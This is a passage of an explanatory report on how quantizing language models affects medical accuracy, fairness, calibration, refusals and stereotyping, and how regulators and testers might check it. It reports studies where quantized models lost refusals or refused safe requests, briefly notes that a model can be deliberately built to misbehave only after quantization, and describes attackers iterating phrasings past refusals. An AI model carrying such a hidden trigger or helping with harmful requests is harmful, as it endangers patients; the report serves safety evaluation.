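The largest of these studies, *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 language models on eight biomedical datasets. For each kind of task, the median change was about one point or less on a 100-point scale at both 8 and 4 bits. The average loss at 8 bits was larger, up to 5.4 points, because a few models did very badly.

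One of these, Llama-3.3-70B, dropped from 73.2% accuracy to 55.5% at 8 bits but only to 70.5% at 4 bits on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. On PubMedQA, another set of medical questions, both quantized versions scored about five points higher than the original. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, lost less than one point on MedQA at either precision.

Two medical models also did much worse at 8 bits on some tasks. Zhan and colleagues found that these models followed instructions less well and sometimes produced repetitive or nonsensical text, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models had lost medical knowledge. A test plan should count nonsensical answers separately from fluent but wrong diagnoses, because a doctor would notice the first kind of failure but could more easily miss the second.

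Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, studied five smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, and concluded that 8-bit quantization is a safe default. On multiple-choice questions, no model lost more than 1.9% of its original score at 8 bits. They used different quantization software from that in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment. The failure of Llama-3.3-70B shows that Twagirayezu and Mitra's conclusion doesn't extend to every model and method.

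At 4 bits, the models' results varied widely. Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical model, fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on MedQA, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a point. The study's most striking figure is a 19.7% loss for the medical model BioMistral-7B. This is a relative loss, from 21.3% to 17.1%, on four-option questions where guessing would score about 25%. The figure is less informative than it looks because the model scored below chance before quantization and so had little measurable knowledge to lose.

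Twagirayezu and Mitra got erratic results when they calibrated with 128 MedQA questions instead of Wikipedia articles. The 4-bit Llama3-Med42-8B's score rose from 26.0% to 56.1% on one exam but fell from 56.9% to 26.6% on MedQA itself, the source of the calibration questions. A manufacturer that changes the calibration text would need to repeat all its tests, including those on tasks the new text was meant to help.

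Exam questions may also be a poor guide to clinical work. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about individual patients' records. Quantization to 4 bits reduced accuracy slightly in several models and greatly in others. The study also found that high overall accuracy did not show how clinically serious the remaining errors were.

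A quantized model may answer correctly but explain its answer less well. In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026) quantized the weights, activations and key-value cache of four language models to 4 bits. An existing quantization method preserved accuracy on medical questions but could substantially weaken the explanations. In one case, a patient with pancreatic cancer had nerve pain despite taking morphine. The original and quantized models both chose the correct treatment, but the quantized one added an unsupported claim that the patient's morphine and laxative might have contributed to the pain. A doctor who uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer could be misled, and a test that marks only the answer would not detect the problem.

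### Patient groups and rare findings

Average accuracy can stay the same after quantization even if accuracy falls for one group of patients. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) quantized the weights of models that classify skin conditions. They grouped patients by sex in one image collection, ISIC 2019, and by skin type in another, Fitzpatrick17k. The table gives their results for DeiT-Tiny, a small model.

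| Images | Precision | Average accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 32-bit | 81.3% | 81.0% | 0.8 |
| ISIC 2019 | 8-bit | 81.3% | 81.0% | 0.7 |
| ISIC 2019 | 4-bit | 81.4% | 79.1% | 5.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 32-bit | 53.0% | 47.0% | 12.1 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 8-bit | 53.0% | 47.0% | 12.0 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 4-bit | 45.5% | 40.2% | 10.6 |

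On ISIC 2019, the worst group lost almost two points of accuracy at 4 bits, but the average rose slightly because another group gained. On Fitzpatrick17k, the gap between groups narrowed at 4 bits because the worst group lost nearly seven points and the other groups lost even more. The second result would pass as an improvement under a plan that limits only the gap, so the plan should also set a minimum accuracy for each group.

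Such minimums are hard to test in small groups. At the flip rate in the worked example, a group of 50 patients with pneumonia would give an interval of about 6.5 points either way. To meet a two-point margin, the manufacturer would need about 530 patients with pneumonia in that group, even if the test found no loss. It could recruit extra patients from small groups, accept a wider margin for those groups, or have a doctor review every flip.

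This problem is worse for rare findings. If a condition appears in 10 of 10,000 scans and the quantized model misses two more of them than the original did, sensitivity for that condition falls by 20 points but overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. Even if the two models agree on all 20 examples of a rare disease, the true flip rate could still be as high as 14%.

Direct evidence on rare diseases is scarce. Twagirayezu and Mitra examined 19 conversations about medical emergencies within a larger test. Qwen2.5-7B's score on them fell from 0.289 to 0.212 at 4 bits, while its score on the whole test barely changed. They treat the drop as a reason for further study because the sample is so small. *GreenAid*, a system for identifying plant diseases, is a rough comparison for difficult cases. Its 8-bit version lost 0.31 points of accuracy overall but 0.9 to 1.7 points of F1 score on the five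 hardest categories.

### Confidence after quantization

Many devices report a probability as well as an answer, and doctors may act on that probability. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80 of them should have it. (This meaning of calibration is different from the one in "calibration data".) Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sort cases into bands by the model's confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

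According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered language models' confidence in the correct answer, mostly on questions where their confidence was already low. Later medical results are less clear. In Hasan and colleagues' malaria study, the 8-bit model's calibration error rose by only 0.09%. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) tested language models on biomedical classification and found differences in calibration error between precisions, but it had no confidence intervals for them, so it drew no conclusion about whether quantization helped or harmed.

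Poor calibration is often easier to repair than lost accuracy. The same study used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant chosen on 200 examples, the calibration error of one 8-bit model fell from 0.295 to 0.083 on another 200. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the model's answers, so it can't reverse a flip.

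Quantization can also flip answers that the original model gave with high confidence. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, these flips were rare and occurred only in 4-bit versions, one of which reversed an answer that the original had given with 96.9% confidence.

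## Refusals, bias and truthfulness after quantization

Quantization to 8 bits usually changes a language model's refusals and biases very little. Below 3 bits, models often stop refusing harmful requests or stop correcting stereotypes. Results for 4-bit models are mixed. In one experiment, models usually kept refusing harmful requests, while in another, some models lost most of their refusals. The results differ partly because researchers chose different models and methods, and partly because they scored the answers differently.

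### Attack success rate and perplexity

Researchers usually test refusals by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model helps with. It rises as the refusal rate falls, although a badly damaged model may produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor help.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, instead measure the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. New refusals on other prompts can offset these losses in the attack success rate but not in this measure, so a study that uses it will tend to report more harm.

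Engineers often check a quantized model with perplexity, which measures how well it predicts a sample of text. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token a probability of p_i, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A model can lose a refusal with almost no change in perplexity, because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request has a 55% chance of opening with a refusal and a 45% chance of opening with help, and the software always picks the more likely opening. If quantization changes these figures to 48% and 52%, the model helps instead of refusing. In a 1,000-token test text that included the refusal, the change in that one token's probability would raise perplexity by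 about 0.014%.

### Refusals

Ordinary 4-bit quantization often leaves refusals intact. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, the attack success rate at 4 bits was no higher than at 16 bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

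Prasad and Pal made their 8-bit models with GPTQ and their 4-bit models with AWQ, so they can't fully separate the effect of bit width from the effect of the quantization method. Their results are also for average attack success, which can hide both increases and decreases.

Temperature caused more problems than quantization. At higher temperatures, vulnerable models became much less consistent about whether to refuse, even when the average attack success rate changed little. The risks from temperature and quantization did not systematically add to each other. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found similar inconsistency in models tested repeatedly with different random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. A tester who runs each request only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of quantization.

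Quantizing the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, can do much more damage. Xu and colleagues quantized only the cache in 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and left the weights at 16 bits. They tested the models on 1,894 prompts from five sets, which covered harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary instructions.

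Perplexity was an unreliable guide to how many refusals a model lost when its cache was quantized. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but an engineer would have noticed the problem because its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals, even though its perplexity rose to 31.

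The losses often came suddenly. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one, so a tester can't safely extrapolate from one bit-width to the next. A model that refuses fewer unsafe requests can also refuse more safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. In a test of over-refusal, it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and it refused 85.2% of the safe requests, up from 2.0%.

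Conversations can produce different results from single requests. In tests that built up trust, switched context or used role-play, Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 75% of its earlier refusals, while Mistral-7B lost none despite its losses on AdvBench.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

Developers often check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this shortcut works. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models from four families, none above the 7-billion-parameter class. Some combinations used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at seven levels of precision, and 11 others used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

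Kadadekar measured quality in three ways. BERTScore compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words the two share, and a coherence score measures how well the parts of the text fit together. The safety tests covered refusals, resistance to attempts to talk the model out of refusing, truthfulness and bias.

A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than two percentage points but refusals fell by at least ten. There were nine of these, and one near miss in which quality fell by slightly more:

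| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
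| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers. A developer who looked only at BERTScore might have released all of them.

The largest losses are less clear-cut than they look, because the quality scores were misleading too. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same experiments, attributes the apparent quality improvement in the 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B to degenerate, repetitive output, which someone reading the answers would probably have noticed. The 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B, with losses of 12 to 23 points, are better examples of a hidden danger.

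Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety moved together as each model's precision changed. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 97% of pairs would have mixed signs if quality and safety were unrelated and each of the six models was equally likely to show a positive or negative correlation. The result is consistent with no dependable relationship, which is enough to rule out the shortcut, but it doesn't show that quality and safety truly move in opposite directions in some models. Kadadekar treats the hidden dangers as the decisive evidence.

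A quick check of refusals can at least show which models need a full safety test. Models tend to open refusals with stock phrases, but in the dangerous versions the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a score, which flagged all ten dangerous versions for full testing and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. However, Kadadekar set the score's weights and cutoffs on the same 45 versions, so anyone using it on other models would have to recalibrate it. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Kadadekar advises testing quality and safety in parallel and requiring a model to pass both.

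### Stereotypes

Average bias scores can hide changes in individual answers, as average accuracy can. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions that the given text doesn't answer. For example, the text might mention a rich applicant and a poor one, and the question might be which of them lied. The right answer is that there is no way to know.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 of these questions to three models at five levels of precision. They asked each question five times, for 911,100 answers in all. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits. They then looked at questions on which a model had never given a stereotyped answer at 16 bits, and counted those with at least one such answer after quantization:

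| Model | New stereotyping at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal say that perplexity does not reveal these changes, and they report in their abstract that 4-bit quantization raises it by under 3% for all three models. Their figures show a rise that small only for Mistral-7B. Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which a developer would surely have noticed.

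Some of the new stereotyping could be chance, because one stereotyped answer in five was enough for a question to count and the study didn't rerun the original models for comparison. But chance should affect the 8-bit models about as much as the others, and fewer than 1% of their questions changed, so most of the effect at 4 and 3 bits looks real. Quantization also removed some stereotypes. On questions that the 16-bit models nearly always answered with a stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits.

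Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that changes in bias in opposite directions often cancel out in the average score. They quantized ten models in five ways and compared 5.1 million answers across 13 sets of questions. On one set, 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even when the average score did not change significantly. When average scores did change significantly, they were about equally likely to improve or worsen.

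The change in bias varied by social group. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%.

Multiple-choice questions don't show what a model writes when it can answer freely. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked models to continue 160 articles that opened with a stereotype. Another 320 requests, in eight languages, asked for advice, stories and posts about social groups. The models were Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen.

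At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined to continue the stereotype in 85.6% of its article answers, and Gemma did so in 63.4%. Quantization down to 4.0 bits per weight never lowered these shares by more than 1.1 points, but they fell sharply below 3 bits. The table gives changes in percentage points from each model's full-precision version, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. Bonsai is compared with full-precision Qwen.

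| Model | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change in endorsements | Answers that only repeated the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 6% or less |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 6% or less |

The most compressed Qwen models often failed to write anything new. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing but agreed with the stereotype more often. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests. The 2.79-bit Qwen passed every refusal and multiple-choice check, even though a quarter of its articles were just repetition. The usual short tests therefore missed most of what had changed.

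### Truthfulness

There is less evidence on truthfulness. Rath and Maliakkal cite an earlier study of Llama-2-Chat in which 8-bit quantization had little effect on hallucinations, or invented facts, but 4-bit quantization noticeably increased them in several fields, including biomedicine. Their own tests showed a similar decline. When there was no way to know the answer, the models correctly said so 76.4% of the time at 16 bits but only 63.1% at 3 bits. Guessing is particularly dangerous in medicine, where a patient's record may not contain the answer.

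Truthfulness is also harder to score than refusal. Kadadekar's two AI judges agreed on 91.1% of refusal tests but only 73.8% of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A small change in a truthfulness score may therefore reflect how the answers were judged more than any change in the model.

### Why the experiments disagree

Models quantized to fewer bits generally change more. In the study by Hua and colleagues, simple 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of average bias scores, while 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. The number in a format's name is only a rough guide to how many bits a model uses. Ferrara measured the files and found that two "3-bit" models used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of the network stay at higher precision. Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models probably use between 2.79 and 4.01 bits per weight, a range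 Ferrara did not test, so their worse results don't contradict Ferrara's.

Formats with the same number of bits can affect refusals differently. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B with three kinds of 8-bit cache. In a simulation with evenly spaced values, the model lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it lost 7.1% with one floating-point format and 30.3% with another. The format with the 30.3% loss covers the widest range of values but leaves the largest gaps between them.

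The quantization method also matters. In Kadadekar's tests, which used an AI judge, 4-bit GGUF versions changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, while one AWQ version changed it by 56.8 points. Some of this gap may again come from the true number of bits, since Ferrara's "4-bit" GGUF files used about five bits per weight. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods* (2025) had people rate the safety of 4,268 answers from four models and found that the best method at 4 bits varied.

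The same quantization method can affect model families differently. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Such differences probably explain much of the conflict between Kadadekar, who found serious losses in several AWQ models, and Prasad and Pal, who mostly found none. Kadadekar's worst results came from two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2, and Prasad and Pal's worst came from a model with 3 billion weights.

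Some quantization methods also train or adjust the model on sample data, and harmful samples can make it much less safe. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate of 0.3%, using only ten examples at a time. With the AQLM method at 4 bits, the rate rose to 18.5% after ordinary examples and 77.4% after harmful ones. At 8 bits, the figures were almost as high, at 17.1% and 75.3%. Precision made little difference, so most of the damage probably came from training on the examples rather than from rounding. A company using such a method still has to check the data as carefully as the number format.

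Chen and colleagues' result for AWQ needs similar caution. They report an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit model, but they used sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. The original model's rate under those settings was already 29.8%, so quantization added about 13 percentage points.

Finally, the result depends on who or what scores the answers. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's keyword search and AI judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The choice of scorer can also change whether a model passes. The table of hidden dangers shows the 3-bit Llama 3.2 1B losing 13.6 points, but by the AI judge's scores, no model in that format changed by more than 8.2 points. The largest losses, above 50 points, are too big for the choice of scorer to explain.

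In Ferrara's tests, rebuttals from the 2.22-bit version of Gemma fell by 27.6 points when Claude judged the answers, but by 9.8 when Google's Gemini did. Both judges also labeled more answers as rebuttals than a human annotator did in a sample of 80. Claude counted some answers as endorsements when they merely repeated the opening, until Ferrara added a rule against it. A tester who uses different judges for the original and quantized models could easily create or hide a loss.

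### Why refusals can fail when other abilities survive

Uncertainty accounts for many of the changes. Hua and colleagues found that answers flipped 10% to 20% of the time when the model was very unsure, but usually less than 2% of the time when it was confident. When they trained models to be less certain before quantization, more answers flipped. This suggests uncertainty is a cause, although the training may have altered other things too.

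For the cache, Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Each cache entry is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. Refusals seem to depend on a few directions in the space of possible entries, whereas perplexity reflects the whole space. If all channels share one step size, the channel with the widest range of values makes the step larger, as an outlier weight does, and channels with narrower ranges lose detail.

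Suppose the widest channel has a range of 100 and the channels that matter for refusals have a range of 10. Four bits allow 15 steps across the widest channel, each about 6.7 wide, so a refusal channel covers only one and a half steps. Giving every channel its own step size would cut the refusal channels' steps to about 0.67. The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the step, so it would fall by 99%. In general:

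reduction in error = 1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

Here R_c is the range of each refusal channel and R is the widest range of any channel. If the refusal channels are the widest, R_c is close to R, and separate step sizes barely help.

Models also differ in which layers are vulnerable. When Xu and colleagues reduced the cache of just the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B to 3 bits, the model lost 68.8% of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers could each cause a loss of more than 10%.

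Researchers have no equally good explanation for weight quantization. Kadadekar examined the internal direction associated with refusal in 17 versions of the models and found that it hardly moved, even in dangerous versions. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but in both safe and dangerous versions. For now, developers have to test a quantized model's behaviour to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests.

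Ferrara's results suggest that "safe behaviour" isn't a single ability either. Full-precision Qwen declined to continue 26.1% of the articles, while the 1-bit Bonsai declined only 2.9%. Gemma at 2.22 bits declined about as often as before quantization but wrote far fewer corrections. Counting refusals would have been enough to detect Bonsai's change, but detecting Gemma's would have required counting corrections.

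### Preserving and restoring safe behaviour

One approach is to protect safety while quantizing. Wee and colleagues' alignment-aware method, also published as *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), keeps the quantized model close to the original, which had learned to refuse, and pushes it away from an earlier version that had not. Rath and Maliakkal note that the method is meant to limit safety losses at 4 bits, but doubt that such general methods will fully prevent new stereotyping. With *Q-realign* (2026), a developer who has to quantize a model anyway can restore its safety in the same step.

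*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to keep the most important weights at higher precision. On English bias questions, ordinary AWQ quantization lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy only from 58.6% to 56.3%. But Ferrara cites the same paper as evidence that quantization harms fairness most in other languages, so testing only in English could make a repair look unnecessary.

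Chen and colleagues developed *Q-resafe* to repair a model's safety after quantization. It uses the original model to help create examples of safe behaviour, then trains the quantized model to prefer the safer of two answers. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to avoid harming other abilities. Chen and colleagues report that this restored safety to about the original level with little loss of usefulness.

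Xu and colleagues repair the cache without training. Depending on the model, they keep some layers at 16 bits or give each group of 64 channels its own step size. The table shows the share of refusals lost on AdvBench before and after the repair.

| Model | Cache precision | Repair | Extra cache memory | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
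| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Groups of 64 channels | About 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2-bit | Groups of 64 channels | About 3% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Groups of 64 channels | About 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong repair can be almost useless. Grouping the channels in Qwen-2.5-7B still left it with a loss of 88.2%. More protection doesn't always help either, since keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping the first two. A developer therefore has to test the repaired model too. Even a good repair may leave a loss that matters. After repair, Mistral-7B still complied with about one in 14 of the requests it had originally refused.

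These repairs address accidental damage, but Kadadekar also cites work showing that someone can deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after it is quantized.

### The cost of a safety audit

Xu and colleagues' audit checks only how quantizing the cache affects refusals, and it takes about 35 minutes per model on one graphics processor (GPU). A tester quantizes the cache one layer at a time and runs at least 50 prompts to find the layers that matter most for refusals. At the most sensitive layer, 20 prompts are usually enough to compare shared and separate step sizes and choose a repair.

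A broader audit takes much longer. Ferrara used 457 GPU-hours to generate answers from 15 model versions, or about 30 GPU-hours per version. Open-ended questions took 361 of those hours and conversations took 70. The refusal and multiple-choice checks took only 26, although Ferrara ran them on fewer versions. The tests that revealed the most serious changes also took the most GPU time. These figures exclude the judging by commercial AI models and the time a person spent checking a sample.

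The number of prompts limits what any audit can show. If a quantized model still refuses all 500 test requests that the original model refused, the tester can be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than about 0.6% of refusals on similar requests. That may be good enough when a lost refusal means a rude reply, but not when it means advice on a fatal dose, and the estimate doesn't apply to requests of a different kind.

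### Larger models and medical models

Larger models are not reliably safer after quantization. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models among those with up to 14 billion weights. In the cache experiments, Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits and the smaller Mistral-7B did not, but Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. The models with 27 billion and 31 billion weights that Ferrara tested held up well at about 4 bits and above, which is encouraging because they are also among the most recent. Kadadekar warns against applying the hidden-danger results to models much larger than 7 billion weights. The biggest commercial models are larger still, and outsiders usually can't compare their quantized and full-precision versions.

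These experiments mostly used general-purpose models, so their results may not carry over to medical ones. Developers often make a medical model by fine-tuning a general one, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A medical model may therefore have weaker refusals even before quantization. In Prasad and Pal's study, the model with the weakest safety before quantization degraded the most. Zhan and colleagues found that two medical models followed instructions less well at 8 bits, which is another reason not to assume that 8-bit quantization is harmless.

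The results also depend on which requests are tested. The standard lists contain many blatant requests for help with crime, which a model may refuse with high confidence. A patient who asks how many painkillers are dangerous could be worried about an accidental overdose or planning a deliberate one. The model's answer to that question is more likely to be uncertain, and quantization changes uncertain answers most often. A manufacturer would need to write such requests with clinicians and run them on the original and quantized versions of its model.

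## How clinical performance checks differ from behavioural safety checks

A chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care has to pass both kinds of check. Clinical performance checks measure how often it gives ordinary patients the right advice, while behavioural safety checks test what it does when someone lies to it, tries to trick it or asks for something dangerous. Quantization can worsen results on either kind of check without affecting the other, so a manufacturer that runs only one may miss the damage.

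### Five differences

The table compares the two checks for this triage chatbot.

| | Clinical performance check | Behavioural safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Messages typical of the intended patients | Any message the chatbot might receive, including hostile ones |
| Correct answer | The level of care that clinicians would choose | A reply that avoids harmful conduct without refusing needlessly |
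| Main result | Average accuracy, overall and by patient group | The rare reply that could kill someone |
| Judges | Clinicians, or the patient's later outcome | Clinicians, security testers and often other AI models |
| Value once the test is known | Lasts if developers never see the cases | Fades as developers block known attacks and attackers invent others |

A manufacturer can test the chatbot on a sample of its intended patients. If 2,000 adults describe new symptoms to it, the share who get the right advice is a fair estimate for similar adults elsewhere. Nobody can sample hostile messages this way, because nobody knows how many people will ask for a fatal dose or how they will word the request. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee, notes that slightly rephrasing a request can change a model's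 answer and that testing every conceivable input is unreasonable. A refusal rate therefore describes only the messages that testers wrote.

In triage, the correct answer depends on what the patient has said so far. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) turned medical dialogues and consultations into 500 cases and scored a model's advice after each new message from the patient. If a patient reports only dizziness, the model should ask for more information. If the patient then mentions weakness on one side of the body, the model should send them to emergency care. Given a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented, eleven models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right step.

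Clinicians can disagree about the correct answer to a clinical case. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians rate the urgency of 112 written cases on a four-level scale. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed about 63% of the time. For a behavioural check, the manufacturer can write its own rule, such as "never help anyone choose a fatal dose", but people may still disagree about whether a particular reply breaks it.

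The answer format can also change the score. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite a study in which ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined the four cases behind that figure. Models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original study's format and 50% when they answered the same cases in free text. In every free-text error, the model advised same-day care, which counted as too slow. A tester who used different formats for the full-precision and quantized versions could mistake this effect for damage from quantization.

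Average accuracy is a poor measure of the most dangerous errors. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, 97.1% of the chatbots' wrong answers overstated the urgency, so their accuracy scores mainly reflected false alarms. The errors most likely to be fatal were the 23 cases, out of 415 trials, in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent. In 2024, the FDA's advisory committee recommended that manufacturers report error severity and stress test results along with error rates, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting.

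Both kinds of test become less useful if the cases leak into a model's training data, so Hua, Na and Ayubcha keep 134 of their 1,059 scored rounds out of the public release. Safety testers also have to keep writing new attacks, because an attacker who learns that the chatbot blocks one trick will try another. A clinical test set can stay useful for years if developers never see it, since the symptoms of an illness such as appendicitis don't change in response to testing.

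### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of emergencies. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a tester sees none, 95% confidence rules out any value of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A bound of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4,700 trials to stay below 0.1%. A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million emergencies.

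Independent trials are hard to obtain. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 415 emergency trials using only 28 written cases, each given to up to 15 chatbots. If all the trials had been independent, the 95% interval for the rate of missed emergencies would run from about 3% to 8%. They allowed for the overlap and reported 1.8% to 15.9%. Similarly, a manufacturer could reach 3,000 trials by running 100 emergencies 30 times each, but it would learn little about emergencies unlike those 100.

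The rule also relies on future messages resembling the test messages, but an attacker deliberately writes messages that don't. Suppose 0.1% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request get past the chatbot's refusals. An attacker who picked phrasings at random would have a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. A real attacker would do better by studying each reply and adjusting the next attempt. They could then publish the phrasing that worked, and the chatbot's failure rate could be close to 100% for everyone who copied it.

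Safety testers can give skilled attackers, human or automated, a fixed number of attempts and record how many they need to succeed. After quantization, testers should have them search for new attacks from scratch, because the quantized model may have weaknesses that the original did not. Replaying attacks that failed against the full-precision model would only show whether those attacks now work.

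### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA combines both kinds of check in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and on its web page the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The comment period closed on October 19. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

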